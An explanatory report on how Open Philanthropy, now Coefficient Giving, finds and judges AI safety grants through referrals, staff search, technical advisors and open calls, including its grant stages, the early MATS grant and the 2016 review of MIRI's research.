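# How AI grant opportunities reach Open Philanthropy: referrals, technical advisors and open calls

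## The funder and the path from an idea to a grant

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a US philanthropic funder and adviser. Its staff find and recommend grants on behalf of wealthy donors, for causes including malaria vaccines, housing reform and farm animal welfare. It is also by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm. It has funded that field since 2015.

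Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. GiveWell (2017) dates Open Philanthropy's independence to June 2017, though its money still came from Good Ventures. For most of Open Philanthropy's history, its people worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to its communications director in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

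That description fits less well now, but Good Ventures still supplies most of the money. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including a little over $200 million from other donors. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it had given $7 billion so far, mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and was on track to give about $2 billion in 2026.

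When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, its internal programmes became funds that any large donor can join. The AI work now sits mainly in the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. The mission and the partnership with Good Ventures did not change. For anyone studying the grants, the more important change is that each fund now shows its own selection of featured grants, whereas Open Philanthropy kept one central database. The founders chose the word "open" in 2014 partly to signal unusual transparency, and at the time staff published notes from nearly every conversation with experts. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that this practice ended as the organisation grew.

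Partly for that reason, the size of the AI giving is hard to pin down. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list kept by the online charitable grants platform Manifund, puts Coefficient Giving at $409 million across 232 grants in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder on the list that year, moved between $60 million and $75 million. The $409 million is the sum of two public listings, $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from a second fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Some of the second fund's grants may have little to do with AI, which would make the total too high. But the public listings omit some very large grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026. Coefficient Giving has also said that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding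 alone, more than the listing shows for the whole AI fund. About $400 million is a reasonable estimate, though probably a low one.

The figures for 2026 are even less clear. In May, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of the AI grantmaking teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that he expected around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures. Two months earlier, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By the start of November, the public listings showed about $287 million. Coefficient Giving had also promised $1 billion to the charities GiveWell recommends, in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). The two $1 billion sums would use up the $2 billion that Smith reported and leave nothing for vaccine research, housing or animals. Presumably some of these numbers are commitments and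 others are payments, but nobody has published an explanation that reconciles them.

### Noticing an opportunity and judging it

Grant opportunities reach Open Philanthropy's staff in three main ways. Staff search for promising work themselves and take referrals, which are suggestions from people they know that a person or project deserves a grant. They consult technical advisors, who are researchers outside the grantmaking staff, about research questions and particular proposals. They also run open calls, which are public invitations to apply for funding on stated subjects. Open Philanthropy calls these "requests for proposals", or RFPs.

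How the funder finds an opportunity and how it judges one are different questions, but discussions of these routes often conflate them. Other grantmakers keep them apart. When EA Funds, which runs several donor-supported funds, opened a new AI fund in August 2026, its announcement, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, listed "deal flow" and "expertise" as separate reasons to give through a fund. Deal flow means hearing about projects in the first place. Donors without it tend to fund whatever is easiest to find, which is often what least needs their money. Expertise comes from reading thousands of applications and following what became of them.

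The routes differ in how much they affect who gets noticed and how proposals are judged. An open call mostly changes who gets noticed, because strangers can apply, but the people who read the applications may be the same few staff who would have judged a referral. A technical advisor mostly affects the judging, although an advisor who mentions a colleague's project in passing has also made a referral. The complaint that the funder favours insiders could therefore mean that outsiders never come to anyone's attention, or that staff see their proposals and mark them down. More open calls would help with the first problem but might not help with the second. The second also leaves more evidence, because the funder has files on the applications it rejected but no record of projects it never heard of.

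A project can also pass both tests and still go unfunded. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, a former temporary grantmaker for another AI safety funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could each absorb an extra $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving was pleading for staff when it could simply fund them. The reply in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* gave several reasons why a well-regarded group might have a funding gap. Some groups want money from other donors so that they don't depend on one. Some could use more money well, but less well than the alternatives. Others had received a grant recently, or were waiting for an investigator with time to look at them. Outsiders can't tell a project that is waiting from one that staff have ignored or turned down.

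Muehlhauser sorts his teams' grants by where they start. Some start as inbound proposals, which applicants send to the funder through an open call or otherwise. Those sent without an open call are unsolicited proposals, and Open Philanthropy used to tell people that it expected to fund very few of them. Other grants are renewals for existing grantees. The rest start with staff who decide that something ought to exist, look for a founder and help that person set it up. This is the most ambitious form of proactive grantmaking, in which staff look for, approach or help create grantees instead of waiting for applications. Muehlhauser said the AI teams were shifting towards it because good applications had not arrived for many of the gaps they saw. He also said that it takes far more staff time per dollar.

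EA Funds takes the opposite approach with its own, much smaller grants. Its staff argue that a funder who starts from a view of what should exist will miss projects that nobody thought to ask for, and that accepting applications from anyone will turn up some of them. Both arguments can be right, since a funder's search finds projects it has already imagined, while an open call depends on who happens to apply. Some schemes combine the two approaches. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which opened in September 2026, is a public call for founders that includes a list of initiatives staff want someone to start.

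### The five stages of a grant

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides a typical grant into five stages, with the warning that details vary by grant and by fund.

The process starts with what the funder calls strong interest. A grant investigator, the staff member who examines a possible grant and argues for or against it internally, identifies a person or organisation that might make a good grantee. The two first discuss the work and what a proposal might include. If the investigator wants to continue, they write a short note for a few reviewers, including their manager or another senior colleague. The reviewers say how interested they are and which questions need an answer. This step is meant to save both sides from producing detailed plans for a grant that senior staff are unlikely to support.

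This stage affects who gets funded more than the four after it, because the investigator makes the first move. Someone with a good project and no link to the funder can publish, attend conferences and hope that an investigator hears of them, but cannot start the process. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its conflict of interest policy that investigators are "often closely tied to the community of other funders and grantees". The policy requires each investigator to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might create a conflict. A relationship disclosure, which states such ties between the funder's people and a grantee, can expose bias in how an investigator judges a friend's proposal, but it does not affect people the investigator has never met.

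An open call reverses the order because the applicant starts the process, often with an expression of interest (EOI), a short form that staff use to decide whom to invite to write a full proposal. Since the funder has the case in writing from the outset, it may skip the strong interest stage and take the application directly to conditional approval. Reading the application presumably replaces the stages in between.

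Open-call applicants can skip the first stage, and so can some people the funder already knows well. Staff commonly leave it out for renewals that are not much larger than the previous grant. They also leave it out for "discretionary" grants, which certain senior staff can recommend from a small pool of money without the standard approval. Some funds use the stage only for especially large or complex grants.

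The next step is the investigation, in which the investigator asks what the potential grantee wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, how much money they want, and what they would do with more or less. The grant may fund a single project or provide general support, which an organisation can spend as it chooses. An investigation usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time. Complex or multi-year grants take four to six months and often more work.

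The 20 hours are up from the 2 to 10 hours that Open Philanthropy gave before it changed its name. That earlier account described four stages, starting with the investigation. Open Philanthropy had no standard application form and rarely asked for formal proposals. The investigator usually started with a one-hour call, then built the case through emails and further calls, with perhaps a few informal pages from the applicant. This spared people a lot of speculative writing, but they had to get the call first. Open Philanthropy said an investigation could take a week or less if the grant was small or urgent, or if staff knew the organisation well. Familiarity could therefore speed up a grant even after staff had noticed the opportunity.

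If the case still looks strong, the investigator seeks conditional approval. They expand the earlier note and send it to their manager and senior leadership, who discuss it with them and decide whether to recommend funding. The grant is effectively decided at this stage. The applicant takes no part in the discussion and depends on the investigator's understanding of the project and willingness to argue for it. The process often takes only one or two weeks and usually requires nothing more from the applicant. Occasionally the approvers want a substantial change, such as a narrower focus or funds for an extra hire, and the investigator reworks the proposal with the applicant.

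Formal approval is mostly legal and administrative. Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs most of the staff, generally recommends grants rather than paying them itself. A sister entity or an outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, carries out legal checks and makes the grant. In 2024 the median wait from formal approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and for US nonprofits other than universities, 40 days for nonprofits abroad, 50 for US universities and 76 for universities elsewhere. Adding the typical times together gives roughly two to four months from the start of an investigation to payment for a simple US nonprofit, and four to six for a foreign university. These totals exclude the strong interest stage, for which Coefficient Giving gives no typical length.

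Until the partner finishes, nobody can legally promise the money. In practice, more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone ahead, and most of the exceptions were grants that the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. Open Philanthropy gave the same percentage when it had recommended just over 3,500 grants, so perhaps a dozen or two had not gone ahead by then. This percentage is no reason for an applicant to be confident early on, because it covers only grants that leadership had already agreed to. Coefficient Giving gives no such figure for people who had a first conversation and heard no more, or whose investigation ended without a recommendation.

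In the last stage, evaluation and close, most grantees don't have to submit formal written reports, though the law requires them in some cases, such as grants to individuals or for lobbying. The investigator checks in by phone or with a form, commonly every six months. As an eligible grant nears its end, a renewal investigation begins. It resembles the first but can be quicker, and it focuses on what the grantee has done since. When Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team declines to renew a grant, it often funds the grantee for one more year at the same level.

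Much of the value of first noticing a project comes from renewing its grant later. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who thought there should be a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The programme began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which now trains several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and supplies a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. Berger uses the example in the Coefficient Giving letter to show how the benefits of early grants compound, but he does not mention how the students' idea first reached Open Philanthropy.

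## Finding grants through staff search and personal referrals

On a page for potential grantees that was online in April 2024, Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected to identify most grant opportunities through "proactive searching and networking" and to fund very few unsolicited proposals. It had no formal process for these proposals, warned that it might not reply, and did not accept any on immigration policy or macroeconomic stabilisation. It still invited anyone to suggest a grant for their own project or someone else's.

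Open Philanthropy has kept this policy since it was renamed Coefficient Giving. In its 2026 account of the grant process, it wrote that its staff typically identify most grantees directly and only "occasionally" run open calls. This describes the organisation as a whole, and the AI teams don't always fit it. Technical AI safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, which Berger, in a letter for Coefficient Giving, attributed partly to an open call.

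Funds also differ in how open they are to unsolicited proposals. The fund for housing and economic growth welcomes them, according to Coefficient Giving's *Apply for a Grant from the Abundance and Growth Fund*. Grantable's *Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking*, a grants directory listing, quotes the funder as saying that it almost never funds unsolicited proposals in that area, which includes AI. The listing has no date and may repeat an old page.

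Coefficient Giving's *Our Funding Criteria* reports that its science and global health research fund has historically funded about 1–2% of the unsolicited proposals it received. There are two reasons not to apply this rate to AI grants. The fund lets researchers send a short description of a proposal they have already submitted elsewhere, so a speculative email takes almost no effort. Its staff also approach the people they most want to support, so many of the best projects never arrive as unsolicited proposals. Still, at that rate staff receive between 50 and 100 unsolicited proposals for each one they fund, so a small team would understandably prefer to search for projects itself.

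### From a name to a write-up

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university research groups, to hire machine learning engineers. The engineers would work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's one-sentence explanation was that, after conversations with "various professors and students", staff believed CHAI would make more progress with more engineering support. Open Philanthropy had already funded CHAI's launch and BERI's work with it, so its staff had reason to be talking to these people anyway.

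Staff also learn of potential grantees while studying a subject. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists possible tasks for trainee grantmakers on the technical AI safety team. Trainees may assess whether a possible project is important, neglected and tractable, interview outside experts about it, and pitch neglected work to potential grantees. Experts who are asked about a research area will often mention who is good at it, which is a referral even if unintended. The trainees come through MATS, itself a grantee, so the funder's contacts also supply some of the people who search for grants.

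Other funders are another source of leads, though they know fewer of each other's grantees than an outsider might expect. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser said he was unfamiliar with many of the latest grantees of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which works in the same small field. Coefficient Giving already supported many others.

Once a name has come up, an investigator has to decide whether to get in touch. Open Philanthropy's published description of its process begins after this decision. The decision presumably depends on who made the suggestion, how well the work fits current priorities and whether the investigator has time.

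At the first call, the person may have no plan, or one that the investigator thinks is too small, and the plan can change a lot before a grant is made. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on the technical AI safety team, gives an example in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025). A researcher named Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 for computing time for one experiment. Mendel spoke to Gross a few times and encouraged him to think bigger. Further conversations, which brought in Rajashree Agrawal, led to a $1 million grant to try to found something ambitious in formal software verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should. Gross and Agrawal went on to found a startup called Theorem, and they say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Mendel told the story to attract job applicants, so he had good reason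 to choose a favorable example.

The senior colleagues who read the investigator's first note may never have met the person or whoever recommended them, so it matters a lot whether the investigator can explain the work to someone outside the field.

The later steps can now go very quickly. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Emily Oehlsen, who leads the AI and biosecurity grantmaking, writes that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Oehlsen doesn't say how that conversation came about.

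### What a referral tells an investigator

An investigator has to judge both whether a project is worth doing and whether the applicant is the right person to do it. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a 2026 essay by the developer of a training course for AI safety grantmakers, treats these as separate skills. A referral helps mostly with the judgement about the person. Former colleagues know whether someone finishes what they start and how they behave when an experiment fails, which a written plan doesn't show. In a young field, where many applicants have few publications and no record of running anything, a referral may be the best evidence available. It is more useful if the investigator has seen how the same referrer's earlier suggestions turned out.

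A referral is much weaker evidence about the project. The person making it rarely knows what else the money could fund, or what the funder has learned in confidence. Muehlhauser wrote that he had specific information that made him pessimistic about some Survival and Flourishing Fund grantees. A friend recommending one of those groups might not have had that information.

Several referrals for the same person can also be weaker evidence than they seem. Three researchers who share an office have probably heard the same talks and discussed the same colleague with each other, so they may not have formed their opinions independently. An investigator can also learn almost nothing from the absence of a referral. A person whom nobody mentions may be doing poor work, or excellent work in a city where nobody knows the staff. Because referrals can miss people like this, critics accuse the funder of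 favouring insiders.

Staff may also struggle to understand what they hear. One critic, who had had three calls with Coefficient Giving, argued in a comment on Mendel's post that most of its grantmakers lack a detailed technical picture of the hard parts of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The critic wrote that most people who talk to the staff want money for something specific, which makes it hard to use those conversations to change how the staff think. The critic added that researchers who do have this technical picture are often bad at engaging with mainstream experimental work on its own terms, so staff probably give their views too little weight.

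This is one person's impression, but the staff concede part of it. Mendel wrote that when his team isn't funding something, a likely reason is that the team lacks the time or "the right expertise to tell good proposals from bad". Another grantmaker said that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less effective grants in theory and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because the others knew those areas less well. So a referral in a subject nobody on the staff knows may not lead to a grant, even if it comes from the right person.

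### Why the funder relies on people it trusts

Grant investigators rely on referrals partly because they have little time. When Mendel wrote in November 2025, the technical team had three grant investigators. The team made more than 200 grants that year, or roughly 70 per investigator, which is more than one a week. The team grew during the year, so the load per person was probably higher at the start. An investigator with that workload can't study every project from scratch, and a recommendation from someone reliable saves days.

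The more ambitious reason is a theory of philanthropy that Open Philanthropy called "hits-based giving" in a 2016 essay, by analogy with venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. The theory compares grants by expected value, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. On this view, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as another $1 million grant that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing, because both prevent 500 deaths in expectation. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, if success would be large enough.

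The essay's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. If projects like these account for most of the good that philanthropy does, a funder should avoid any rule that would have screened them out. The essay rejects several such rules, including requirements for strong evidence or expert agreement. It also argues that staff shouldn't have to be able to justify every grant fully in writing.

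Without those rules, staff need something else to keep them from simply funding whatever excites them. The essay proposes deep knowledge of a field, which staff can acquire themselves or get through a "high-trust relationship" with someone who has it. Funders with only shallow knowledge tend either to duplicate what others already fund or to pick up attractive projects that better-informed funders have turned down for good reason.

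The essay accepts that this means relying on friends. Open Philanthropy deliberately hired specialists with strong connections in their fields, and some were friends with the people best placed to advise them or receive grants. The essay argues that excluding those friends would mean losing some of the best ideas, a loss it calls "unacceptable" when a handful of projects matter so much.

This argument seems to support listening to friends, up to a point, but it doesn't justify ignoring strangers. If a few projects account for most of the impact, missing one because nobody on the staff knew its founder loses as much impact as missing one because a friend stood aside. The argument for not reading strangers' proposals has to be that reading them takes too much staff time, and it gets weaker whenever the funder can afford more staff or a cheaper way to sort applications.

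Berger has since softened the theory a little. He wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he had expected the most cost-effective grants to be either very safe or very risky, but now thinks high-impact giving is possible at any level of risk. If he is right, some excellent grants don't require much trust, and a stranger could make the case for them in writing.

### The early grant to MATS

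MATS, Berger's example of an early bet that succeeded, now admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger mentions in a footnote that his wife joined the MATS staff in December. The $250,000 grant in 2019 looks hits-based, because the students had little more than an idea to show an investigator.

How Open Philanthropy found the students is unknown, and even the date is uncertain from the grant records. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* describes a grant of $1,008,127, paid through BERI, for the second cohort. The earliest support it mentions is from November 2021. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* lists a $250,000 grant to BERI in January 2019, but that grant was for engineers at CHAI. Berger may have mixed up the two grants in the letter,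 or an earlier grant to the students may have gone through another organisation.

By November 2021, Open Philanthropy already knew the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, the group the students came from. It had funded the initiative in January of that year. In March it gave BERI $210,000 for the initiative's summer research fellowships, with Claire Zabel as investigator, according to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. If MATS got its first money that November, staff were backing a new idea from people they already supported. If the 2019 date is right, staff noticed the students much earlier, and how they did so is unknown.

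One success can't show that the staff are good at picking grants. Funders who practice hits-based giving expect many failures for each hit, so the useful comparison would be with the outcomes of all the other small grants to students from those years.

### Recruiting founders

With MATS, someone already had an idea to fund. When staff instead see a gap that nobody has offered to fill and recruit a founder for it, they call this "active grantmaking". "Passive" grantmaking covers renewals and incoming applications. Muehlhauser wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that staff have to persuade the founder to take the money, and that they reshape the project around the founder's strengths and views.

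His examples of gaps included technology for verifying international AI treaties, and software that would let AI companies do nearly all their work on frontier models inside a protected computing environment, making the models harder to steal. He also wanted policy work in important countries that other groups had neglected. His team has since closed its open call for AI governance work, partly to free staff for the search.

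Active and passive grantmaking overlap in practice. The MATS listing classifies writing a section of an open call as passive grantmaking, while Mendel describes writing open calls as one way he draws out better proposals. His $1 million grant to Gross and Agrawal began with an incoming request and ended with a new company.

Berger argues that the extra labour can be worthwhile. He writes that many of the funder's best grants far exceeded its minimum standard, but there was nothing to fund until staff had recruited a founder or more or less incubated the organisation themselves. A new organisation can also use much more money a few years later. Until then, it takes staff time that could go to existing grantees, which can also use large sums. In 2026, for example, staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, and $68 million over three years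 for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

He also warns against the "strategic funder" trap, where a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. The danger seems greater when the founder got the idea, the money and perhaps the first introductions from the same few people. Letting founders reshape the project helps if they feel able to say the original idea was wrong.

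Active grantmaking relies even more on personal networks than ordinary referrals do. *What's wrong with grantmaking* objects that it assumes very busy grantmakers happen to know suitable people. The essay proposes separating the idea from the person who will carry it out, and points to the Launch Sequence, a scheme run by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Anyone can propose a project without offering to lead it. The institute pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, then helps find a leader.

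Project Tailwind partly does this, since founders can pitch their own ideas instead of taking one from the staff's list. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* also announces talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. The bounty gives more people a reason to suggest names, but also a reason to suggest people they would not otherwise have vouched for. Paying only for successes should limit such referrals.

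Grants range from $200,000 for exploring an idea to $200 million or more for a large organisation, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Staff invite promising candidates to submit a proposal, and especially strong ones may go straight to a short pitch meeting. Staff do not expect to answer every submission, so a founder whom a scout has already mentioned to them may still have a better chance of being heard.

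## Using technical advisors to judge research

Open Philanthropy was asking AI researchers for advice before it made its first AI safety grants. In 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky, later its executive director, met with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety, to discuss the institute's strategy. Two science advisors, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, joined him.

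By 2016 Open Philanthropy had named four technical advisors. When MIRI (2016) announced a grant that they had helped to assess, it listed them as Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley; Steinhardt of Stanford; Christopher Olah of Google Brain; and Amodei of OpenAI. Steinhardt was still a graduate student, and Christiano had been a PhD student the year before.

At first the advisors mostly helped staff understand the subject. In Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), Christiano discusses whether faster AI progress would leave society less prepared. Open Philanthropy's *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015) covers whether some computer security research might take decades but would matter only once AI was much more capable. Open Philanthropy also asked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt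 which goals in machine learning were being neglected by industry and other funders.

In 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the advisors were also helping staff work out which technical problems most needed funding and how soon AI might transform the world. He thought AI researchers could best judge which problems were tractable and which researchers were impressive. Open Philanthropy had co-funded an open call in 2015 in which a panel of experts chose the grantees, and he wrote that it would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had had to choose them.

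The advisors also shaped what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. In June 2016, all four and two other researchers published the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out five technical problems related to accidents with AI systems. Karnofsky (2016) called the four "friends and technical advisors" in a blog post with the same title, and recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund.

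One of Karnofsky's reservations was that staff might be in an "echo chamber", with their closest advisors and the effective altruism community reinforcing what they already believed. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) As a partial check, staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they didn't know well, deliberately including likely critics, and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk.

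### The 2016 review of MIRI

The best public record of the advisors' work concerns MIRI. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mainly tried to persuade people that advanced AI could be dangerous. In 2013 it turned to technical research, most of it on Agent Foundations, an agenda for describing mathematically how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. Open Philanthropy was considering giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. But MIRI's research did not always fit an academic subfield, and few people had the background to judge it.

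MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four dealt with "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to statements that logic settles but that nobody has had time to work out. One reviewer gave the example of a digit of pi so far along that no one has computed it. Under traditional probability theory, the chance that this digit is 7 is either zero or one, because calculation alone determines the digit. A probability of 1 in 10 is more useful to anyone who hasn't done the calculation.

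The remaining paper, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", described software that lets a formal proof system called HOL reason about its own proofs. MIRI cared about this because an AI system that rewrites its own code would need a way to trust the reasoning of the new version.

Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff. This would give a better idea of what additional hires might achieve, and it would avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Christiano.

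Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the advisors and outside academics different questions. His email to MIRI appears in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016), a response by MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares. Beckstead asked the academics whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved our understanding of reasoning with limited computation. He asked the advisors how far each paper advanced MIRI's own agenda, whatever they thought of that agenda, and how much doing more work of this kind would help with AI risk.

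Two of the four advisors reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. It reported two outside reviewers for each of three papers and one for the HOL paper, for which it struggled to find anyone suitable. Those add up to seven outside reviewers, and it did not account for the eighth.

No outside reviewer assessed the fifth item, a result on "logical induction", because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, wrote reviews of the result after seeing a presentation on it.

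Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make AI safer, including many conversations with MIRI's staff. Finally, Dewey, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a full day to discuss their views.

### The verdict and the grant

The HOL paper did best in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the result an important milestone.

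The reviewers thought much less of "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", a paper on predicting the results of long computations. Neither thought it was a big advance, though they disagreed about how hard its results were to derive. One wrote that any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought a postdoc or junior professor with the right knowledge would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. The second reviewer also found gaps in MIRI's proof. Soares agreed that it was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

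The advisors' doubts were mostly about relevance. One thought the problem that the HOL paper addressed would probably never arise, because they expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped. Another reviewed "Inductive Coherence", a paper on probabilities for mathematical statements, and objected that it guaranteed only what a reasoner would believe after enough time to think. A real system has to act after a limited time, and could be dangerously overconfident at that point while still satisfying the guarantee. This advisor preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrected a popular training method's tendency to overestimate how good a situation is.

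Soares accepted many of the criticisms. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of advanced AI is developed first. Better reviewers would not have resolved this disagreement, because neither question is about the quality of a paper.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its Agent Foundations agenda. It compared the reviewed output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It also concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. This second conclusion was tentative because some advisors thought versions of the research could be very valuable if done well.

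The advisors agreed most strongly that the research was unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. That judgement has held up, and by 2025 Open Philanthropy was planning for the possibility that AI systems built on large language models would do most knowledge work within a few years.

MIRI received $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal, instead of $1.5 million a year for two. This was still its largest grant up to that time. Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose a figure that would signal substantial but limited support. It gave several reasons for paying anything:

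- its own assessment might be wrong, and few other funders would support such work;
- MIRI might bring more people, and more varied ideas, into AI safety;
- MIRI's newer research on machine learning might turn out better;
- MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values when almost nobody else was discussing it;
- its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

The advisors and the staff making the decision generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early work, so their low opinion of the papers reduced the grant but did not rule it out.

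### What a review can show when few people are qualified

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. According to Open Philanthropy's later summary, Soares warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

If that was true, a negative review gave Open Philanthropy very little information. In a made-up example, a reviewer would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made real progress and 95% of the time if it had not. Someone who initially thought progress was 50% likely should lower that estimate only to about 46% after a negative review. A favourable review, which would be rarer, should raise it to 80%.

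Soares's actual predictions were less one-sided. He gave probabilities that reviewers would call each paper "good", "meh" or "bad", and warned that he hadn't thought hard about them. For the two papers where he gave separate figures on all three questions, his chances of "good" were:

| Paper | Outside reviewers | Advisors, on progress with MIRI's agenda | Advisors, on importance for AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
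| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 10% | 50% | 15% |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 45% | 20% |

By MIRI's own figures, the advisors had close to an even chance of seeing good progress, so it was somewhat informative that they mostly didn't. MIRI expected the outside reviewers to be unimpressed, but they liked the HOL paper, which Soares had given only a 10% chance. This showed that at least one outsider could recognise good work by MIRI without a long conversation. But the HOL paper built on an established field, proof-checking software, where it was just possible to find a qualified reviewer. The other papers had less existing research to draw on.

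Reviewing papers separately may also have hidden some of their value. Soares considered "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" a single result, because each gave a method for one kind of good reasoning and the two methods turned out not to combine easily. He agreed that neither was very compelling alone. Working on that conflict led MIRI to logical induction, which no outsider reviewed. MIRI had also offered a paper on how agents can learn to predict one another, but it was not among the five items reviewed. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of being rated "good" by outsiders.

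Both advisors who reviewed the HOL paper wrote that they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. The advisor who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result. The advisors instead claimed expertise in judging which research would make AI safer, but nobody had a track record in this that could be checked.

Open Philanthropy noticed that Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest of the four, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, and suggested that he might understand the problem better. That is a good reason to give his view extra weight, but people who spend a long time in a small field also tend to become sympathetic to it. Christiano had written a paper with MIRI researchers in 2015. The people best able to understand unusual research are often those who already found it promising enough to study,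 so a funder can't easily tell whether their optimism comes from understanding or sympathy.

An advisor from a different research tradition has the opposite problem. The advisor who reviewed "Asymptotic Convergence" listed work that did more to address learning with limited computation, but admitted that the list was very biased. More than half the listed papers were by Christiano or Steinhardt. The listed work may well have been the best available, but Open Philanthropy was asking people with their own research directions to rank someone else's, only months after those advisors had published a list of problems they thought worth solving.

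### One favourable review and a larger grant

Open Philanthropy renewed MIRI's support in October 2017 with $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The grant's $1.25 million a year was not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016. It had previously expected to wait about two years before reassessing MIRI's research in depth.

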